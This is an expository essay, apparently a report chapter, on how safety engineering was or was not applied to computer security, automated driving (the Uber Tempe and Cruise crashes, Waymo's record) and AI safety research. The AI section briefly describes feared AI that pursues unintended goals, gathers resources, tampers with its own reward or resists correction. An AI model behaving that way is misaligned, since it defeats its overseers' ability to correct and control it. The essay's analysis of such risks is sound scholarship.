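A 1987 directive required agencies to use C2 systems for sensitive information by 1992. The centre completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 over the next eight years, and Lipner thinks the directive worked in that sense. But companies could reach C2 by adding features to existing products, and none began a new system aimed at B2 or above.

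### Did the method fit?

The criteria suited some military computers much better than the rest of the market. Armed forces mainly wanted to keep information secret, whereas banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to it. Even the military found the rules awkward once people began sending messages between secrecy levels. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system that followed the standard model was almost unusable.

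Networks caused further trouble. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's grades were written for standalone computers. In 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating that applied only if the machine had no network connection and its floppy drive was disabled.

By the late 1990s, people who looked for security flaws were finding that rated products resisted attack no better than unrated ones. In 2014 the American successor to the Orange Book scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost. But most rated products had only low or middling grades, so their record is weak evidence of what a design at A1, the highest grade, could do. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, argued that Multics in the 1970s had been more secure than the systems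 on sale in 2002. Both men had helped develop the government's approach, and Schell had led much of that work.

Professional identity explains little of this failure. Digital, Honeywell and IBM employed security specialists, helped draft the rules and spent years trying to meet them. They gave up on the higher certification grades after finding that customers would not pay for them.

### Running code and the Morris worm

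David Clark, one of the internet's main designers, listed the goals of its basic protocols in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The internet had to connect existing networks and keep working when parts of it failed. The list put accountability last and did not include protection against hostile users.

In July 1992 Clark told the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, that its members believed in "rough consensus and running code". He was contrasting them with the formal committees of ISO, which had been developing a rival set of network standards for years. The slogan expressed a professional identity and a dislike of outside authority, but it also described a practical requirement that at least two independently written programs implement a standard and work together before it could advance.

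Testing whether programs could work together helped show whether a protocol was practical, but not how it would behave when somebody deliberately misused it, because the people writing the programs were trying to make them cooperate. The Internet Engineering Task Force later required every standard to discuss security, but acknowledged in its 2003 guidelines that these discussions had historically been weak.

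University programmers had made similar choices when they extended Unix, an operating system popular with researchers. They added commands for logging in to other computers and running programs on them. The National Academies study found that customers then demanded these features, even though the features made systems harder to secure.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program, now called the Morris worm, that spread by itself across the internet. His father was chief scientist at the centre that awarded Orange Book ratings. The worm got into Unix machines through errors in the mail program and in a service that gave information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited the trust between machines that let users move from one to another without logging in again.

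A design mistake made the worm disruptive, though it did not destroy files. The worm was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it ignore a "yes" one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines could do little except run them.

News reports often said that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, wrote in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was there when people made up this figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Nobody made a full count, but Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking a hacker, surveyed the network and put the number at about 2,000.

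Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, but the disrupted network made it hard to reach the people who needed them. Later that month the Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports of attacks and coordinate the response. Other countries and companies created their own teams to deal with flaws after people discovered them. Meanwhile, the government's certification programme, which was meant to prevent flaws, was losing its last large suppliers.

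### Patching as a substitute

CERT passed reports of flaws to the companies responsible and usually published a warning once a fix was ready. Some researchers complained that this gave companies little reason to hurry. In 1993 they started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish the details of a flaw, sometimes with a working attack. This put pressure on companies but also helped attackers. The field gradually settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a deadline. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's research team chose 90 days in 2014.

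Companies also began to pay people who reported flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known "bug bounty" in 1995, for flaws in a test version of its web browser. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Matthew Finifter and colleagues found that Google had spent about $580,000 over three years on 501 bounties for Chrome. One skilled researcher employed for the same period would have cost about as much and almost certainly found fewer flaws.

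Together these practices form a system for finding and correcting hazards, and outsiders do much of the checking. Unlike a five-year evaluation, the system suits products that change every few weeks. But it doesn't require anyone to decide before release how much risk is tolerable, as established risk management does.

The Anderson panel objected that a flawed system might never run out of flaws. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using seven and a half years of records from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were unusually careful about security. Flaws present at the start of the period became rarer, so patching had improved the system. But they made up 62 per cent of all the flaws reported, and half of them took more than two and a half years to find. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), had found no clear improvement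 in a broader set of products. The panel was too pessimistic about careful developers, but even their patching takes years, during which an attacker needs only one remaining flaw.

A patch also protects a computer only once someone installs it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had corrected six months earlier. It reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for any response team. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, it disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down and the operators had a backup. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft had issued a fix, the WannaCry attack forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

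Incidents reported to CERT rose from 132 in 1989 to 137,529 in 2003, after which the team stopped publishing a count. As with steamboat explosions, the total is misleading without a measure of use. The internet grew from about 130,000 computers to more than 170 million over the same period, so there was roughly one reported incident per 1,000 computers in both years. This comparison is crude, because one incident could involve a single machine or many thousands.

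### Microsoft's change in 2002

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda infected hundreds of thousands of machines running Microsoft software. The consultancy Gartner advised affected businesses to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told employees to put resolving security problems ahead of adding features. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while more than 8,000 people took training and searched the existing code for flaws.

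Lipner, who had moved to Microsoft, turned this one-off effort into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Before writing a program, developers drew a diagram of how data would move through it and considered how an attacker could abuse each part. This step resembles a HAZOP study of a chemical plant. After writing the code, they used tools to search it for common errors and tested the program with deliberately malformed data. A separate security team reviewed the result before release. From 2004, Microsoft required the process for most of its major products.

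Microsoft reported large improvements. Lipner and his colleague Michael Howard wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that Microsoft had issued 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over the same length of time after release. The company later counted 66 known flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP.

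These are Microsoft's own figures, and the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look. Vista had fewer users than XP at first, which may have made it a less attractive target, but far more people were hunting for flaws professionally by 2007 than in 2001. The new process probably reduced the number of flaws, perhaps by half, but it still missed serious ones. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited an error also present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to benefit from the new effort.

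Lipner kept the parts of the older approach that a commercial company could afford, such as analysing the design for threats and having someone other than its author check it. He dropped the formal proofs and the wait for a government rating. Prior assurance was workable in commercial software once its supporters had adapted it. Microsoft adopted it under pressure from customers, about twenty years after Digital started on its secure VAX.

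### Compulsion by law

For most of this period, software companies faced little legal pressure. Their licences disclaimed responsibility for most losses, and governments relied mainly on their buying power. Britain went further in April 2024 by banning easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices and requiring makers to say how long they would provide security updates.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It exempts some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, design it accordingly, sell it without known exploitable flaws and supply updates, normally for at least five years. Most will be able to assess their own products, but some of the more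 sensitive products will need an outside assessment.

The duty to report attacks began on schedule on 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due a month after the initial assessment.

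The reports go to ENISA and to national response teams, the successors of the team set up after the Morris worm. On 3 September, Brombach (2026) noted in *CRA Reporting* that the submission website was not yet available. It was running by 14 September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

A company that breaks the main European rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Digital could drop its secure VAX and keep selling ordinary computers, because the Orange Book applied only to government purchasing. A company cannot avoid the European rules in the same way without leaving the EU market, and its competitors there must bear similar costs.

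The reporting duty mainly strengthens patching, since it applies only once an attacker has found a flaw. The design rules are closer to what the Anderson panel wanted, though they do not require a proof. They are general, so their effect will depend on the detailed technical standards and on how often authorities check manufacturers' claims about their products. The steamboat act of 1838 failed because it lacked clear standards and serious checks.

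## Automated driving: software companies in an industry with safety standards

Car makers have had a detailed safety standard for electronics since 2011. Software companies that later tested self-driving cars on public roads could therefore borrow safety practices from car makers. Uber adopted many of these practices only after one of its test cars killed a woman.

### What car makers already had

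The ISO 26262 standard covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, including their software. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), engineers start with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. They turn the results into safety goals, then into requirements for hardware and software, and test the finished software against those requirements.

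For each hazardous event, engineers rate how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the strictest development methods. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets a D because it could kill people, cars often travel at that speed, and few drivers could avoid harm. A driverless car gets higher ratings because nobody on board can take over.

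A car can also cause harm when nothing has failed. A camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian while working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as hazards from functions that are correct but inadequate. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger the hazard, then improve the function or restrict where the car uses it. ISO published a preliminary version of the standard in 2019 and the full version in 2022.

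### Where the novelty claim was right

ISO 26262 was a poor fit for the neural networks that self-driving cars use to recognise pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that the standard was written on the assumption that people would program the software, but neural networks learn from large numbers of labelled examples. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers have nothing precise to check the network against.

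Reviewing a neural network's code hardly helps, because the code is the same whether the network has learned well or badly. Checking that tests run every part of the program, as aircraft engineers do, is also uninformative. A single image can run nearly every line of the code without showing whether the network would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that many of the standard's software techniques assumed ordinary programming, though some still applied to machine learning and others needed little change. It recommended separate requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because most system-safety techniques are hard to apply when one large network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

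These objections show which assumption fails, but they don't justify going without hazard analysis, backup brakes or proper supervision of test drivers.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

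| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
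| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had identified this hazard but left it to its operators, whom it trained to expect such people by using motorised dummies on a closed track.

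Uber had also restricted emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the car's maximum, the software delayed braking for one second. This gave it time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator. After that second, it braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the impact.

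A rough calculation shows how much the delay could matter. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

That is about 18 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force at once. Uber had limited how quickly the force could build up, which would have removed most of the benefit. It quadrupled that limit after the crash.

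The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians too. Uber's system switched it off during self-driving because the two companies' radars might interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

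That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, according to the NTSB. But the agency stressed that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, and get worse as the systems become more reliable.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then had one person do both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars, and provided a tablet to make recording easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018.

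Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other factors it cited were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Arizona prosecuted the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

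The novelty of neural networks explains only part of this. The sequence of events began when the software failed to recognise Herzberg, but engineers have long protected people from unreliable components with independent backups and a second person keeping watch. SAE, an engineering society that sets many vehicle standards, published guidance on training and supervising test operators in 2015.

### What Uber changed

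Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking.

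Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars to stop the interference and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command took precedence. The technical conflict had been real, but engineers solved it within months once Uber made it a priority.

Uber also created an independent safety department under an experienced head, let any employee ask for testing to stop, and hired a specialist from aviation to build a safety management system. Uber expected the system to take four or five years to complete, but sold the self-driving group to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

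Professional identity does not explain Uber's earlier neglect of established safety methods very well, since the company later brought in outsiders and adopted their methods without renaming them. The evidence for pressure to move quickly is better, because Uber itself linked its switch to one operator per car with running more cars.

### UL 4600 and the argument over compulsion

UL, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600, a standard specifically for automated vehicles, in April 2020. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that he was the standard's primary author and had worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years.

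UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument long used in offshore oil, that covers the whole automated vehicle. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes it as an umbrella for other standards and expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or a military equivalent under it. The standard includes long lists of prompts to remind developers of hazards they might overlook, but it lets them choose the tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that, for perception, developers must report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there.

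This flexibility suits a young technology, but it also lets developers set their own safety target. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. An independent assessor must check conformity, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be a company employee. The Robot Report noted UL's own warning that conformity does not guarantee a safe vehicle. UL 4600 also focuses on finished vehicles, so it would have given Uber only limited help with its test programme in Tempe.

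Uber supported voluntary standards and released its own safety-case framework in July 2019 for anyone to use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, discussed all three standards in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (Federal Register, 2020). It also discussed both voluntary and compulsory oversight, but did not make the standards compulsory. ULSE, UL's standards body, describes compliance with UL 4600 as voluntary.

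Koopman argues that regulators should require developers to follow standards their own industry helped write. In his view, this would replace old regulation with new regulation without sacrificing innovation. A standard like UL 4600 allows new designs because it specifies what a company must demonstrate and lets the company decide how to build the car.

The record of voluntary reporting supports him. NHTSA had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, and by late 2019 it had received 16, though California alone had approved 62 test permits by January of that year. The assessments varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having NHTSA review them. Pennsylvania did better with a voluntary permit. All six companies testing there applied because they valued the state's approval,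 and officials asked each of them for more information before granting it.

Companies reply that the methods are still developing, so the law might lock in a poor one. California, for example, makes companies report how often their software gives up control or an operator takes over. A company can improve its figures by letting the software keep control for longer in risky situations, and Koopman himself was among the rule's critics.

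The industry also argues that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In that model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers. A developer needs evidence that its cars meet that condition before releasing them, and a safety case is a way of presenting that evidence. If safety cases were compulsory, the added delay would depend mostly on how quickly regulators could review them.

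### Cruise's crash and Waymo's record

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the designers had intended pulling over to make the car safer after a crash, but the software had not detected the woman underneath.

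In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her. Five years after the Tempe crash, another company's software again failed to keep a usable record of someone it had already detected. Cruise could have required a remote worker's approval before the car moved after such a crash, and could have kept safety drivers on board while it was still developing the technology.

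Cruise's remote-assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for themselves early the next morning. The company then failed to tell regulators plainly about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and the next month General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. Cruise had commissioned an outside investigation, but the investigators excluded its safety engineering and operational safety practices.

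Waymo gave a fuller account of its methods before anything comparable had happened. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes reviews before deployment and monitoring afterwards to avoid unreasonable risk, the same principle as in ISO 26262. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo applied industry standards "where appropriate" and developed new methods where it thought existing ones were insufficient. In 2023 it published the approach behind its safety case, but not the complete case with its evidence. Outsiders can therefore judge the method but cannot check whether a particular software release met Waymo's criteria.

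They can check much more of its crash record. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
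| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death. They were in about three.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or other companies because they have to report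 crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

Waymo's comparison has several limits. It leaves out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Some of the human drivers were drunk or tired, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Many also drove older cars, but this probably matters less, because a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models.

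The data also cannot yet show how Waymo affects deaths. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over the same distance would have caused only about three deaths. And because the figures combine many versions of the software, a dangerous new version could go unnoticed for a while.

Raw crash counts are even less informative. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile had fallen. Crash data also miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, where children may be crossing the road.

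### Why the companies behaved differently

Uber, Cruise and Waymo were all racing to launch a robotaxi service, so competition alone cannot explain why their records differ. Waymo had more time. It began testing in 2009 and drove most of its first 20 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. Uber set up its self-driving group in 2015 and was testing with a single operator two years later. Money probably mattered less, because Cruise, like Waymo, had a rich parent company.

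Waymo had also learned early not to rely on human supervision. In 2013 Google lent partly automated cars to its employees and filmed some of them using their phones and even falling asleep at motorway speeds. It gave up on products that needed a person to take over and aimed for cars that could drive without one. Uber had similar warnings from its own recordings, but it had no safety department to cite the 18 phone violations as a reason to keep the second operator.

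The law explains some of the difference between Uber and the others. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan, and still did not when the NTSB issued its report. But Cruise and Waymo were operating in San Francisco under the same rules when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian. Those rules had not made Cruise wait until its cars could handle such a crash, but they let California take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks.

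The best remaining explanation is that some managers were more willing than others to delay a launch for safety. The evidence is uneven, because investigators examined Uber and Cruise after serious failures, while most of what outsiders know about Waymo's decisions comes from Waymo. Cruise had also described a safety management system in a 2022 safety report, so a company's account of its own methods is weak evidence of how its managers will act under pressure.

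## AI safety research: whether safety engineering applies to AI

Self-driving cars do a familiar job, but some researchers worry about a far more general AI that could do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. They call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they fear that it might pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. In the worst case, people would die out or permanently lose control of their future, which these researchers call an existential risk.

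The community that formed around this fear calls its subject AI safety, but its best-known founders were not safety engineers. Critics say the community has ignored decades of useful experience in safety engineering. Its defenders reply that safety engineers rely on knowledge that nobody yet has about AGI.

### A community with its own forums

Fear of advanced AI is older than the AI safety community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of an AI that destroys everything of value because its only goal is to make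 paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics still regarded the subject as fringe until quite recently.

AI safety researchers talked to one another mainly on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in clear reasoning, and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to win the trust of existing members, and its moderators say working on alignment for a living is not enough. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field still had no conference of its own, though larger AI conferences held workshops on it.

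David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported that researchers outside universities gave him several reasons for not publishing papers in the usual places. They said the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Many also expected AGI within a few years and thought peer review took too long.

Most of the independent groups depend on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the complaint that the field is insular comes partly from within the field.

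Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They looked at its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that these activities had merged several overlapping groups into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, based on their study, that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may all come to think alike.

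People move in and out of the community fairly easily. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), that some computer science professors had taken money from the FTX Future Fund, a donor with ties to the movement, and thought of it as just another grant. Others told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

AI safety researchers adopt methods less readily, even from neighbouring fields. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing techniques. The community's neglect of safety engineering therefore seems to be part of a wider habit of not reading outsiders' work, rather than a particular dislike of engineers.

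### What "AI safety" covers

Many people who work on AI safety have no connection with this community. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, include a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and refer to a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening these for relevance, they kept 383, about one in seven.

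They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The table starts with the kind that most papers addressed.

| Risk | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A program misclassifies blurred or unusual images |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answers |
| Misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control | An AI's goals differ from people's preferences |
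| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries dangerous actions while it is learning |
| Adversarial attack | Somebody alters an input or the training data to cause errors |
| Changing conditions | The world no longer resembles the training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | An AI tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers about human extinction fell into the smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) added that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. The two researchers concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety work in fields such as aviation.

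The review is good evidence that a large technical literature exists outside the community that worries about AGI. But it left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, so it is poor evidence of what that community does. Searching for "robust" was also bound to find many papers about noisy data.

AI safety research resembles aviation safety partly in subject rather than method. For example, a researcher who makes a program better at reading blurred X-rays has improved one component. A hazard analyst would ask how a hospital using the program could hurt a patient, which might happen even when the program reads every X-ray correctly.

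Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that how a field is defined helps determine which researchers count as experts and get a hearing from policymakers. They want "AI safety" to cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Many in the field reserve the term for research on catastrophes caused by future systems, and others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

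Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a field defined by engineering methods would exclude much of the work that made AI safety distinctive. Bostrom's philosophical argument that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to gather resources isn't engineering, and neither are forecasts of AI risk or proposals to license large models. The charge that AI safety researchers have reinvented safety engineering can therefore apply to only part of their work, mainly how they test AI systems and decide whether to release them.

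### The charge of needless reinvention

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who counted himself among those worried about existential risk, called the "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. The next year he said that researchers should write a proper specification for AGI, however painful that was. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out the right behaviour and the acceptable error for each kind of use.

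"Wholesale" was an exaggeration, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini list 13 works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, including one that Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published in 2013. But applying safety engineering's methods is harder than recommending them, and critics trained in system safety argue that AI researchers have misunderstood the discipline's main ideas.

In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report to inform governments before a summit in Paris. A week later, Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) that the experts had defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argued that this definition made safety a property of the software, when safety depends equally on the people who use the software, their training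 and the organisation around them.

Dobbe argued that the experts had confused safety with reliability. A face-recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet airlines use them safely because they get fresh measurements and train their pilots for surprises. Leveson has made the same point about other software for decades. Dobbe acknowledged that the experts had recommended system safety, but noted that their summary left this out.

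Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers derive a component's requirements from the safety needs of the whole system, so nobody can call a model safe without knowing where people will use it. For dangerous work, he would often prefer a simpler system built for one purpose.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is mainly about vocabulary. In it, Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, argued that AI researchers mistake alignment for safety. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people want, which engineers call a requirement, while safety concerns the harm the system might do, including when it does exactly what they want. For example, a passenger may want a self-driving car to reach the right address as fast as possible, but the car still needs a speed limit outside a school.

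The distinction is useful for a car but less clear for AGI. If the main hazard is a machine that wants to harm people or doesn't care whether it does, giving it better goals removes the hazard by design, which is the option system safety engineers rank highest. Khlaaf answers that developers would still have to assess the risks of a well-meaning machine. That is right, but it means alignment is one part of safety, not a misunderstanding of it.

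In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for something weaker. In established practice, engineers judge a safety case against a level of risk that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who suggested that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks of ordinary life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and elected governments should decide whether to accept it. No government has set such a limit for AI, so the companies set their own in their safety frameworks.

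According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies kept the names of safety engineering methods but changed the methods themselves. That would give the companies some of the credibility of nuclear engineering without its obligations. This differs from the resistance of a profession that refuses outsiders' methods and later adopts them under new names.

In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues denied in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI's novelty requires people to invent safety from scratch. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They studied disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger, and argued that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand but organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting.

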